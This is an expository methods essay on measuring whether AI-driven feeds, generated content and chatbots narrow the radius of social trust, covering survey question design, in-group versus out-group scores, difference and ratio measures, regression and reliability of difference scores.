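# Measuring whether AI-mediated information environments narrow the radius of social trust

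## What the radius of trust is and how it differs from the amount of trust

The radius of trust is how far a person's trust in others reaches beyond family, friends and their own group. Social scientists use the idea to describe which people the trust covers, which the amount of trust leaves out. They mostly study trust with surveys, and for decades their main tool has been the question of whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people.

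Two people can give the same survey answer, that most people can be trusted, even though their circles of trust have little in common. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, illustrate the problem with two invented respondents, Hanna, who pictures a friend, and Hans, who pictures a stranger. When they asked 1,500 people in the United States whom they had had in mind as "most people", 31% mentioned people they knew personally.

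### Kinds of social trust

Social trust is the expectation that other people will not harm or cheat you. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness* (Bauer 2014) defines the strength of person A's trust in person B to do X as A's own estimate of the probability that B will do it. If Peter lends John 20 euros and thinks there is a 90% chance of getting them back, his trust in John is 0.9. Trust in this sense is a belief rather than an act, since Peter might lend the money under pressure while expecting to lose it. The belief can be wrong, because John's actual trustworthiness is a separate quantity. A fall in trust can also be accurate, for example if strangers have started to cheat more often.

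Some sociologists define trust in terms closer to action. *The Sociology of Trust*, by Schilke, Reimann and Cook, defines it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone while presuming that they will not exploit that vulnerability.

The kinds of social trust differ in who is trusted. Generalized trust is trust in people in general, including strangers. In-group trust is trust in people one knows or counts as one's own, such as family, friends and neighbours. Much of the literature calls this particular or particularized trust. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, point out that scholars use that label both for trust in people one knows and for trust in people of one's own kind. The two usually overlap, but a believer may trust a member of her church she has never met and distrust a neighbour of another faith whom she meets every day. Out-group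 trust is trust in strangers and in people of another religion, nationality, party or other group.

The amount of trust is how much a person trusts others, whoever they are, while the radius is how wide a circle of people that trust covers. *Historical pathogen prevalence and the radius of trust* (Kammas and Sarantides, 2022) measures an individual's radius as out-group trust minus in-group trust. The result is usually negative because people on average trust those they know more than those they don't. The radius narrows when out-group trust falls relative to in-group trust, which lowers the number. The choice of who counts as in-group can affect the findings. The paper calculates one radius with only family as the in-group and another that also counts neighbours and personal acquaintances. Its finding that societies with a history of infectious disease have a narrower radius was robust for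 the family-only in-group.

US survey figures show how easily a fall in the level of trust can be mistaken for a narrowing of its radius. Hernandez Ramones, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), at the Pew Research Center, report that the share of US adults who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and a 2023–24 poll again found 34%. Trust in neighbours has fallen too. According to the Pew Research Center, 44% of adults now trust all or most people in their neighbourhood, down from 52% in 2015. The two questions differ in wording and cover different years, so the sizes of the declines can't be compared directly. Still, the figures fit a general fall in trust at least as well as they fit a narrowing of trust to private circles.

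### Fukuyama's circle of cooperation

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama took the term "radius of trust" from Lawrence Harrison, who had used it in a 1985 book on underdevelopment in Latin America. Fukuyama's *Social Capital and Civil Society* (1999) defines the radius as "the circle of people among whom cooperative norms are operative". He uses "cooperative norms" to mean habits such as honesty, keeping commitments and returning favours.

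In this original version, the radius belongs to a group and can be wider or narrower than the group's membership. According to Max Weber, Puritans had a duty to deal honestly with everyone, so their radius extended beyond their sect. The American Association of Retired People had more than 33 million members, most of whom paid dues, received a newsletter and had little reason to cooperate with each other except on pensions and health benefits. Its radius may have included only the staff at headquarters.

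Fukuyama put the idea into a formula for a society's stock of social capital, meaning the informal norms that help people cooperate. Each group contributes

(1 / rₙ) × rₚ × c × n

and the society's total is the sum over all its groups. Here n is the number of members and c is how cohesive the group is. The radius of trust, rₚ, equals 1 when cooperative norms cover exactly the membership, and more than 1 when they reach outsiders. The last term, rₙ, is a "radius of distrust", at least 1, which grows with the group's hostility to everyone else. Nobody can fill in these numbers, as Fukuyama concedes; some are subjective estimates and others do not exist. The formula is useful for its structure. He expects c and rₙ to rise together, because the bonds that hold a group together also set it apart. A country made up of the Ku Klux Klan, the Nation of Islam and the Michigan Militia would have plenty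 of cohesion and very little social capital.

The distinction matters in practice because a society can keep warm ties within its groups while cooperation between them fails. The standard example is Montegrano, the political scientist Edward Banfield's pseudonym for a southern Italian village he described in 1958, where people trusted their own families and distrusted everyone else, including politicians. Fukuyama argues that such a narrow radius also encourages corruption, since an official who owes honesty only to relatives and friends can feel entitled to steal for them. Large modern societies need people to take risks with strangers every day. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) compared countries and found that the link between trust and civic attitudes and behaviour depended on a wide radius.

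Fukuyama's suspicion of strong in-group ties is more open to dispute. If he were right in general, people with more in-group trust would tend to have less out-group trust. Newton and Zmerli found the opposite in the World Values Survey of 2005–07, which they believe was the first survey to measure in-group trust across many countries. People who trusted their own circle more also tended to trust people in general more. They think in-group trust is necessary for generalized trust but not sufficient. Someone who trusts everyone must also trust their family, but the people of Montegrano trusted their families and no one else. A researcher who sees in-group trust rise therefore cannot infer that out-group trust has fallen, and needs to measure both.

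### Measures that pass for social trust

Many studies of AI and trust don't measure trust between people, but later writers cite them as if they did. A quick way to check a study is to identify B and X in Bauer's scheme, meaning who is trusted and what they are trusted to do.

In institutional trust, B is a government, a court or a parliament. In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted their federal government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026). The Pew Research Center has found that Americans who trust other people also have more confidence in institutions, so social and institutional trust are somewhat correlated, but neither is a substitute for the other.

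Trust in news can change much faster than trust in "most people", which took 46 years to fall by 12 points. Pew Research Center's *How connected do Americans feel to their neighbors?* reports that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in national news outlets rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

When people trust AI, the trusted party is a piece of software. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) used a typical item, on how much people trust chatbots such as ChatGPT "to give you reliable information on topics you care about". *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) defines its subject as users' "generalized positive expectations" of generative AI, which sounds like generalized trust but has nothing to do with strangers. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports that people chose guidance from an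 AI more often as their trust in human informants declined, a pattern it calls deferred trust. *Conditional Values* (2026) notes that some people welcome AI because they think existing institutions are corrupt or biased. A rise in trust in AI could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in social trust.

The hardest case is affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political party and towards the opposing one. Definitions often include trust. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024), for instance, defines it as liking and trusting one's own side while disliking and distrusting the other. But the usual measures leave trust out. Researchers ask how warmly people feel towards each party or, as in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, whether they would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to support the other party. Neither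 question measures whether people expect their opponents to cheat them. Someone can dislike a neighbour's politics intensely and still expect him to return a lost wallet. Party is also only one of the ways people divide in-group from out-group, and warmth towards political opponents reveals little about trust in foreigners or strangers.

Affective polarization, like the radius of trust, is calculated as the difference between an in-group score and an out-group score. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that after a conversation with a chatbot, this gap fell from 53.4 to 47.2 points among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans. A smaller gap could mean that people had warmed to the other party or cooled on their own, so the two scores also need to be examined separately. Most of the change came from warmth towards the other party, which rose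 by 4.3 points, while warmth towards people's own party fell by only about one.

### Feeds, generated content and chatbots

An AI-mediated information environment consists of the feeds, search answers, generated texts and images, and chatbot conversations through which people learn about the world and each other. AI systems in this environment rank content, generate it, and converse with people.

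A feed-ranking algorithm selects and orders the posts a user sees. For example, someone might open a social media app and find a stranger's furious post above her cousin's wedding photos. People created both posts, but the algorithm determined their order.

Generated content is text or images that an AI system produced, such as a rental site profile that the host had a chatbot write. Suspicion of AI authorship alone can damage trust in the person behind the words. *Social Media Clones* (2025) recounts work by Jakesch and colleagues, who found that people distrusted Airbnb profiles more when they took them to be AI-generated. It also reports that readers trusted the sender of an email less once they learned that an AI had been involved. This is social trust in the strict sense, since B is the host or the sender, not the software.

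Conversation means direct exchange with a chatbot. For example, a voter might ask a chatbot why people in the other party think as they do, and get either a fair account or a caricature.

We have no reason to expect feed ranking, generated content and chatbots to affect trust in the same way, so a finding about feeds is weak evidence about chatbots. Ranking changes whom users come across, while generated content can make them doubt whether a message reflects its sender at all. A conversation with a chatbot may replace one with a person.

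### Randomized experiments and standard deviations

Suppose a survey found that heavy chatbot users trust strangers less than other people do. Chatbots might have lowered their trust, but the same pattern would appear without any such effect if people turn to AI when they distrust humans, as the work on deferred trust suggests.

A randomized experiment is the standard way to test whether an AI system changes trust. Researchers randomly assign each participant either to use the system or to a comparison group that goes without it or uses a different version. Because the assignment is unrelated to age, party or earlier trust, the two groups are alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. If their trust later differs by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference. Landesvatter and Bauer used the same principle on a small scale when they randomized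 the order of their trust questions, which let them attribute differences in the answers to the questions' wording rather than their order.

To compare effects across studies, researchers also need a common unit, because a one-point change means less on a seven-point scale than on a four-point scale. They usually use the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly how far a typical answer in a sample lies from the average. If answers on a four-point scale average 2.5 with an SD of 0.8, a drop to 2.42 is a drop of 0.1 SD. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average, and a drop of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Because the SD depends on the sample, the same drop equals more SDs among people whose answers are more alike.

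The question about AI is whether researchers can distinguish a deployed system's effect on out-group trust from its effect on in-group trust. A deployed system is one that people use in their ordinary lives, as opposed to a mock-up that volunteers see for an hour. If a feed is so full of scams that its users become warier of everyone, including relatives, their level of trust falls but its radius may stay the same. If a feed full of hostile posts about foreigners leads its users to trust foreigners less but their families as much as before, the radius narrows. An experimenter who asked only about trust in "most people" could record the same fall in both cases.

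## Choosing survey questions that separate strangers from friends

Most of the evidence on trust in strangers comes from a question that does not mention strangers. The standard trust question is "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted", with the alternative that "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Scholars usually credit it to the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann and date its first use to a 1948 election survey, according to Bodor, Hegedüs and Grünhut (2025), in *Content Validity of Conventional Questionnaire-based Measurement of Trust*. The World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in dozens of countries, has used it since 1981. *Trauma and Trust*, a study of refugees, reports that more than 500 research papers rely on it.

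### Yes-or-no answers and 11-point scales

The original question has two possible answers, which give an easily understood percentage. Other surveys, including the European Social Survey, use a scale from 0 ("you can't be too careful") to 10 ("most people can be trusted"). The choice matters for research on AI because any effect of a feed or a chatbot is likely to be small. Someone whose trust falls from 9 to 7 on the scale would probably still choose the trusting answer if there were only two, so the two-answer question would not detect the change.

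The best evidence on format comes from two experiments, one with 12,009 volunteers and one with a random sample of 2,947 people. Lundmark, Gilljam and Dahlberg (2015), in *Measuring Generalized Trust*, varied the wording and the number of answer options. They recommend using a scale of seven or 11 points, dropping the clause about being careful, and asking only whether it is possible to trust people.

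That clause causes trouble because people can be both trusting and cautious. A person can believe that most people are honest and still lock the car. When asked about trust and caution separately, American students scored higher than Japanese students on both. *Trauma and Trust* addresses the problem by adding "It depends" and "Most people cannot be trusted" as answers, although its main analysis groups together everyone who did not choose the trusting answer.

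Bodor and colleagues asked 550 students at a Hungarian university the 11-point version and, immediately afterwards, the yes-or-no version. The totals looked compatible, with 53% scoring 6 or more on the scale and 47.5% saying that most people can be trusted. But students who chose the trusting answer were less likely to have scored 6 or more (49%) than those who chose the cautious one (57%). Two versions of the same question should be positively related. Careless answering or an error in the data seems a likelier explanation for the reversal than anything about trust, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better.

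### Adding fairness and helpfulness

Many surveys combine the standard question with two others. One is whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance or would try to be fair. The other is whether people mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. The European Social Survey has included all three since its first round in 2002. According to GESIS's *Social Trust Scale (ESS)*, an entry in a German archive of survey scales, the questions derive from a misanthropy scale that Morris Rosenberg published in the 1950s.

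The argument for using three items is that every answer contains some random error, from a misread word or a bad morning. If the errors in the three answers are independent and of similar size, averaging the answers reduces the spread of the error by about 42%, so an experimenter could detect a smaller effect with the same number of people.

The gain depends on the three items measuring the same thing, which they don't always do. *Generalized Trust and Financial Risk-Taking in China* checked three similar items with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people's answers to different items rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.47, whereas an earlier study with similar questions found at least 0.60 in each of 31 European countries. The choice of items may partly explain the low alpha in China, since one was about whether society is fair, which concerns institutions as much as people.

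The index has a more basic limitation as a measure of the radius of trust, because none of its three items specifies who "people" are. Averaging the items does not remove that ambiguity.

### Whom respondents have in mind

The simplest way to find out whom people mean by "most people" is to ask them. In *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) gave half of a British sample the standard question about "most people" and the other half a version about "people in your local area". They then asked all the respondents who had come to mind when they answered. About 42% had thought of people they knew and only 22% of people they didn't. Those who had thought of people they knew reported substantially more trust.

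Landesvatter and Bauer used the same follow-up question to compare wordings in the United States. When asked about "most people", 31% of respondents pictured someone they knew. Changing the wording to "people you meet for the first time" barely lowered the share, to 30%. One respondent had thought of "My friends back in high school". With "a total stranger you meet for the first time", the share fell to 13%.

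The word "stranger" might have created a new problem, since parents and police teach children to be wary of strangers. Landesvatter and Bauer checked for this by counting how many people described someone or something negative. The share was 8.7% with the total stranger wording and 10% with "most people", which was not a significant difference.

They also tested questions that name a specific act, such as whether a total stranger would repay a loan of $1,000, keep a damaging secret or look after a child. These questions are better in principle because they specify what the person is trusted to do, but they didn't make people any more likely to picture a stranger. Scores were also lower than on the general questions, which leaves less room to measure a further fall.

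### The six World Values Survey items

The political scientist Christian Welzel designed a set of six questions that name the people to be trusted, and the World Values Survey introduced it in the round that began in 2005. Interviewers ask how much the respondent trusts each of these groups:

- their family
- people in their neighbourhood
- people they know personally
- people they meet for the first time
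- people of another religion
- people of another nationality

Researchers usually measure in-group trust by averaging the answers about family, neighbours and acquaintances, and out-group trust by averaging the answers about the other three groups. Respondents can answer "trust completely", "trust somewhat", "do not trust very much" or "do not trust at all". QoG's *In-Group Trust*, an entry in the Quality of Government Institute's data catalogue, describes the usual scoring, from 0 for the least trust to 1 for the most.

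Suppose a woman trusts her family completely (1) and her neighbours and acquaintances somewhat (0.67 each). Her in-group trust is 0.78. She trusts people of another religion somewhat (0.67) but does not trust strangers or foreigners very much (0.33 each), so her out-group trust is 0.44. Subtracting the in-group score from the out-group score gives a radius of about −0.33.

The answer options affect these numbers as much as the groups do. In the 2017 US round of the World Values Survey (2024), 10% of respondents said they trusted their neighbourhood completely and 61% somewhat, for a total of 71%. The Pew Research Center instead asked people how many of their neighbours they trust, and about half said all or most. Most of that gap must come from the wording. A researcher who switched from the first question to the second halfway through a study could mistake the difference for a sharp fall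 in trust between neighbours.

### How Delhey, Newton and Welzel estimated the radius

*How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* also used the six items, with data from 51 countries, to infer what people in each country mean by "most people" without asking them directly. For example, suppose half the population gives the trusting answer to the standard question in each of two countries. In the first, people who trust strangers and foreigners give that answer far more often than people who don't, while trust in family and neighbours makes hardly any difference. "Most people" there seems to mean the wider public. In the second, the answer depends on trust in family and neighbours, and trust in foreigners makes hardly any difference. The radius of trust is therefore very different in the two countries, even though they have the same percentage on the standard question.

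Delhey, Newton and Welzel turned this into an estimate in four steps:

1. They averaged each respondent's answers into one in-group score and one out-group score.
2. Within each country separately, they used regression, a method for estimating how strongly one quantity goes with another, to relate these scores to the standard question.
3. They compared the two relationships. If the standard question went more closely with out-group trust, "most people" in that country mainly meant out-groups, and the radius was wide.
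4. They combined the radius with the country's level of trust on the standard question. The result is what they call radius-adjusted trust.

In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, so the standard question measured roughly what its users had assumed. The radius of trust was wider in rich countries and substantially narrower in Confucian ones. Welzel described the East Asian pattern in The Local's *Survey* (2011), a news report on the study: "Their trust is extended toward familiar people, but not to strangers." He said the radius was narrowest in South Korea, followed by Thailand and China.

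Adjusting for the radius of trust changed some countries' rankings considerably. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the study, *How far does the radius of trust extend?*, reports that South Korea fell 18 places and Thailand 17, while Argentina, Poland and Slovenia rose the most. According to The Local, Sweden, Switzerland and Norway ranked highest after the adjustment, and Turkey, Rwanda, and Trinidad and Tobago ranked lowest.

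A more direct comparison of the survey answers supports the same conclusion. In the World Values Survey of 2005–08, many people who said that most people can be trusted also said they did not trust people they met for the first time. They made up 33% of those who gave the trusting answer in Western countries, 56% in Latin America, 60% in Africa, 65% in the former Eastern bloc and 74% in Asia. Differences in education, employment and city living explained very little of this variation. China ranks fifth of 52 countries on the standard question, but last if the ranking counts only people who trust those they meet for the first time and don't exclude other religions or nationalities. Britain rises from 31st to third.

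The Hungarian students' answers show, on a small scale, that the standard question can track trust in strangers and still overstate it. Their answers to it correlated more strongly with trust in people they met for the first time (0.47) than with trust in friends (0.30). By Delhey, Newton and Welzel's logic, they had a fairly wide circle in mind. But they rated their trust in "most people" at 5.4 out of 10 on average, and their trust in people they met for the first time at only 3.1.

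### Objections to the country score

The radius-adjusted score is calculated from the pattern of answers across a national sample, so it exists only for countries, not individuals. This is a serious limitation for research on AI, because experiments compare people who used a system with people who didn't. Researchers who need a score for each person therefore subtract in-group trust from out-group trust. Kammas and Sarantides credit this subtraction to Delhey, Newton and Welzel as well, but it measures how much less people trust outsiders than insiders, whereas the regressions estimate whom people mean by "most people".

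André van Hoorn also objected in 2014 that the radius of trust is distinct from its level. He defined the radius as the width of the circle of people among whom a given level of trust exists. Schilke and colleagues adopt this definition and point out that Delhey, Newton and Welzel's amount of trust combines the two. A country could therefore drop in the adjusted ranking because its people trust a smaller circle, or because they trust everyone less. Delhey, Newton and Welzel rejected the criticism in the same issue of the journal, in *The Radius of Trust Problem Remains Resolved* (2014). Sociologists have still not settled on a single measure, and Schilke and colleagues list measuring the radius among the field's unfinished tasks.

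Van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, then used a multilevel model, which analyses people and their countries together instead of first calculating a score for each country. With data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries, he found that the radius of trust was broader in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones. The association was so strong that he suggested treating the radius as part of individualism itself. The multilevel model makes better use of individual answers, but a comparison between cultures cannot show how a change of news feed would affect one person's trust.

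The out-group average also has a weakness, because trust in strangers may differ in kind from trust in people of another nationality. Respondents asked about foreigners or members of another faith know one way those people differ from them, whereas a stranger could differ in any way or not at all. In most countries surveyed between 2005 and 2014, people trusted strangers less than they trusted people of another religion or nationality. Some researchers therefore treat trust in strangers as the best single measure of generalized trust, and trust across religious or national lines as a separate, identity-based kind. Bodor and colleagues left out the religion and nationality items because they doubted that these work everywhere.

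Researchers agree more widely that trust in close people and trust in people in general are separate. *Spheres of Trust* found both kinds in German panel data and, like Newton and Zmerli, found that they were positively related.

An AI system could affect the out-group items in different ways. A feed full of stories about migrant crime might lower trust in foreigners but not in strangers, whereas a wave of online scams might lower trust in strangers but not in foreigners. If one item fell and another rose, the average of the three might not change, so researchers should look at each item before combining them.

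### Measurement invariance

Comparing the trust of two groups assumes that both understand the questions in the same way. Statisticians call this measurement invariance, and they test it by treating trust as a hidden quantity that produces the visible answers:

answer = a + b × trust + random error

Here b is how strongly the answer responds to trust, and a is the part of the answer that does not depend on trust. Metric invariance requires b to be the same in every group. Scalar invariance also requires a to be the same.

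Suppose a survey in two countries asks whether people are mostly helpful. In one country, helping a stranger with a suitcase is ordinary good manners, and in the other it is unusual, even among people who trust each other. If b is 0.8 in both countries but a is 2 in the polite one and 1 in the other, two people with the same underlying trust of 5 will answer 6 and 5. The polite country will look more trusting even though trust is the same in both. But if trust rises by one point in each country, the answers rise by 0.8 in both, so a researcher can compare changes between the countries but not their averages.

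Something close to this happened when Reeskens and Hooghe (2008) tested the three-item index on the European Social Survey of 2002 and 2004, in *Cross-cultural measurement equivalence of generalized trust*. The index passed the metric test but failed the scalar one, and the helpfulness item caused major problems in a number of countries. A ranking of European countries by average score would therefore partly reflect differences in how people read the questions.

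The problem does not arise with every pair of groups. *A Note on the Measurement of Generalized Trust of Immigrants and Natives* ran similar tests in Denmark and found that the trust measure captured the same thing for natives and immigrants. Researchers therefore have to check invariance for the groups they want to compare.

### Anonymous accounts and bots as "most people"

An experiment on AI compares people who used a system with people who didn't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so on average they read the survey questions in the same way. By the end they may read them differently, because the system may have changed whom its users think of as "people".

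A hypothetical respondent spends two months on a platform where most replies come from anonymous accounts, some of them bots. Before, "most people" made him think of commuters and colleagues, and he answered 7 out of 10. Now it makes him think of the accounts, and he answers 4. In the equation, a has fallen and his trust in any particular group has not, but the standard question would record a large loss of social trust. The error could also go the other way if another user decided that the nastiest accounts were bots, left them out of "people" and gave a higher answer than before.

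We don't yet know how often this happens. Landesvatter and Bauer put everyone a respondent did not know personally into one category, so their results don't distinguish a man at a bus stop from an anonymous online account. They also collected their data in July 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

Researchers can test in two ways whether the standard question has changed meaning for people who used the system. They can ask users and non-users who came to mind when they answered, and count the online accounts. They can also adapt Delhey, Newton and Welzel's method and run the regressions separately for each group. If answers to the standard question are more strongly associated with trust in online strangers among users than among non-users, its meaning has probably shifted. Neither test helps with AI agents that fill in surveys in place of people, which is a study design problem.

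### A recommended set of questions

The set below keeps the World Values Survey's six groups, describes strangers more clearly, and adds the groups that an AI system is most likely to affect. For each group, researchers would ask "How much do you trust…?" with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

| Group | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Your family | It anchors the in-group score. Trust is usually near the top of the scale, so a fall would be notable but a rise would be hard to detect. |
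| People you know personally | It covers friends and colleagues, and answers have more room to move in both directions. |
| People in your neighbourhood | It allows comparison with older surveys. Some neighbours are strangers, so the radius should also be calculated without this item. |
| A total stranger you meet for the first time in person | It is the clearest measure of trust in strangers, since Landesvatter and Bauer found that few people picture someone they know. |
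| A total stranger, a real person, whom you first meet online | Comparing it with the previous item shows whether a loss of trust has spread beyond the internet. "A real person" keeps bots out of the answer. |
| People of another religion | It measures trust across a line that many feeds make prominent, and it allows comparison with the World Values Survey. |
| People of another nationality | Content about migration or war could change it without affecting trust in strangers generally. |
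| People who support the party you like least | Warmth towards opponents, the usual measure in studies of polarization, cannot stand in for trust in them. |
| People who support your own party | Without it, a fall in trust in opponents could simply be a fall in trust in anyone political. |

A lower score on the online item may only reflect a rise in scams. A drop in trust in strangers met in person would be more worrying, since a feed gives people little direct evidence about them.

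Researchers should record which party each person likes least at the start and name that party in every later round. Otherwise, someone whose least-liked party changes would be answering about different people from one round to the next.

The survey should begin with the standard trust question, on an 11-point scale, and then ask who came to mind. The standard question is too vague to measure the radius of trust, but it allows comparison with decades of earlier results. Asking it first prevents the list of groups from influencing whom people picture. The groups can then follow in random order. A study that needs exact comparisons with the World Values Survey should instead keep that survey's four answer options and its wording about people met for the first time.

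*What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure* argues that scores from long lists of similar questions partly reflect people's mood and their habit of answering repeated items the same way. Subtraction removes the effect of a bad mood if it lowers every answer equally, but habit is harder to correct for. A bored respondent who gives every group a 6 has a radius of 0, which is wider than most people's, so treated users who had merely grown tired of the survey would appear to have become more open to strangers. Researchers should therefore report the share of respondents who give identical answers throughout, along with the results for each group of respondents.

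## Calculating whether the radius has narrowed

Once the survey answers are in, each respondent has an in-group score I and an out-group score O, both between 0 and 1. That person's radius of trust is

R = O − I

Subtraction throws information away, and quite different changes in trust can produce the same R.

### Four ways trust can change

Suppose a system's users start with an average I of 0.80 and an average O of 0.45, and then one or both scores change by 0.05.

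| Change | I | O | R | Average of I and O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.625 |
| Both fall | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.575 |
| Only O falls | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.600 |
| Only I rises | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.650 |
| Only I falls | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.600 |

If both scores fall, people trust everyone less but R does not change. R drops to −0.40 if users lose trust in strangers. It also drops to −0.40 if a chatbot persuades lonely users to ring their sisters more often and they come to trust their families more, without trusting strangers any less. The last row is the most misleading because R rises to −0.30, which looks like a wider circle of trust, even though the only change is that people trust their friends and families less.

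A study therefore has to report O, I and R. The same change in R can result from a loss of trust in strangers or a gain in trust in people one knows. A fall in O may reflect a general decline in trust rather than a narrower radius.

Van Hoorn's definition uses a fixed level of trust, so the radius could narrow even when both scores fall equally. If that level were 0.42, out-groups would be inside the circle at the start and outside it afterwards. Reporting both O and I lets readers apply either definition.

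Whether a change of 0.05 is large depends on how much people differ. Kammas and Sarantides used World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022 and subtracted trust in family from average trust in the survey's five other groups. With trust converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the difference averaged −0.42, with an SD of 0.24. On this measure of the radius, a change of 0.05 is about 0.2 SD, which would be a large effect for a news feed.

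### Differences, ratios and regression

Subtraction assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in trust, so that a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 offsets a fall from 0.45 to 0.40. Nobody knows whether this is true, because the numbers come from phrases such as "trust somewhat", and the step from there to "trust completely" may be larger or smaller than the steps below it.

A ratio, O divided by I, assumes instead that equal percentage changes are equivalent. It also needs a zero that really means no trust. The ratio starts at 0.56. If both scores fall by 0.05, it drops to 0.53 and shows a narrowing, while the difference, R, shows none. If both fall by 10%, the ratio stays the same, but R rises from −0.35 to −0.315 and the radius appears to widen. Ratios also work poorly for individuals because they become enormous when I is close to zero and are undefined when it is zero. Unequal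 steps on the scale are a problem for ratios too. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), a paper on measuring student learning, points out that raw gains and gains rescaled on the test's own scale both assume equal intervals.

The difference is the better main measure because it is defined for everyone and easy to break into its parts. Researchers should choose it before they see the data and then check whether the ratio leads to the same conclusion. When O falls and I does not change, both measures always show the same direction of change.

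Regression tests the same difference without first calculating R. Each respondent contributes two rows of data, one for in-group trust and one for out-group trust:

trust = a + b × treatment + c × out-group + d × (treatment × out-group) + error

Treatment is 1 for people who used the system and 0 for the others. Out-group is 1 in the rows about out-group trust and 0 in the rows about in-group trust. The effect on in-group trust is b, the effect on out-group trust is b + d, and the effect on the radius is d. If the comparison group averages 0.80 for in-group trust and 0.45 for out-group trust, and the users average 0.79 and 0.41, then b is −0.01 and d is −0.03. With complete data, d is exactly the gap between the two groups' average R, so the regression relies on the same assumption about equal steps. It must also account for the dependence between each person's two answers.

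The test of d prevents the common mistake of concluding that the system damaged trust in strangers but not in friends because only the fall in out-group trust is statistically significant. Suppose out-group trust falls by 0.04 and in-group trust by 0.03, so the estimated narrowing is only 0.01. Each fall has a standard error of 0.018, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the fall in out-group trust is significant and the fall in in-group trust is not.

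The same regression can estimate a separate effect for each group of people. Kammas and Sarantides describe the radius as a slope, the rate at which trust declines with social distance. On the 0-to-1 scale, their respondents trusted acquaintances 0.26 less than family, neighbours 0.30 less, people of another religion 0.46 less, people of another nationality 0.49 less and people met for the first time 0.58 less. An AI system could steepen that slope at one point without changing the rest.

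Researchers who surveyed people beforehand also have to decide how to use the starting scores. *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* (Overall, 1989) recommends including them in the regression when the experiment is randomized, because this generally detects effects better than subtracting them from the later scores. Subtracting is better when the groups differed from the outset, as they would if people chose whether to use a chatbot. In simulations of that situation, regression adjustment and percentage changes both produced false positives far too often, while simple before-and-after differences did not.

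### The reliability of a difference

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. Variation here means the variance, the square of the SD. When O and I have the same variance, and r is the correlation between them,

reliability of R = (mean reliability of O and I − r) / (1 − r)

If O and I each have a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is 0.5, the reliability of their difference is 0.6. When each score has a variance of 1, 0.8 of that is real and 0.2 is error. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Subtraction removes much of what the two scores share, such as a generally trusting outlook, but the variances of independent errors add, so 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the difference's variance is error. The remaining 0.6 reflects real differences in radius.

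Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives an equivalent formula for scores before and after a treatment and notes that the reliability of the difference approaches zero as r approaches the average reliability of the two scores. An example from practice is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour, and psychologists subtract reaction times in one condition from those in another. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for the reaction times themselves, but only 0.02 to 0.25 for scores based on the differences between them.

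The problem is milder for trust, because in-group and out-group trust are more distinct than two reaction times. But a reliability of 0.8 is optimistic for a short list of questions. The three-item *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)* has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.67 and a correlation of 0.78 between two sittings. Kammas and Sarantides report a principal component analysis of the six World Values Survey items in enough detail to estimate roughly how the answers correlate. Alpha comes to about 0.8 for the three out-group items and 0.6 for the three in-group items, and the two averages correlate at just under 0.5, so the reliability of R is about 0.5.

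However, alpha may understate the reliability of the in-group trust index. QoG classes the index as formative, meaning that trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances make up the score but need not rise and fall together. Asking the same people again after a week or two would be a fairer test.

Asking more questions makes R more reliable. Doubling the number of equally good items raises a reliability of 0.8 to 0.89. It also raises the observed correlation between O and I from 0.50 to 0.56, because there is less measurement error to weaken it. Williams and Zimmerman (1996) argue in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that textbooks overlook this increase and should hold the correlation between the true scores constant instead. On that basis, the reliability of R rises from 0.6 to 0.75. They also show that, when both scores are equally reliable, equal variances are the least favourable case.

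Averaging two surveys taken a week apart gives the same improvement if the errors are independent. It also evens out passing moods, which extra questions on the same day cannot do. Researchers who want more items about strangers could use the two longer scales that Robbins (2024) examined. One uses strangers' faces and the other uses imaginary strangers, and each covers four areas of trust.

### When low reliability matters

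Low reliability is less of a problem for experiments than it sounds. If the correlation between O and I were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the reliability of R would drop from 0.6 to 0.33, but its variance would also drop, from 1 to 0.6. The standard error of the average would then be nearly a quarter smaller, making the experiment more precise.

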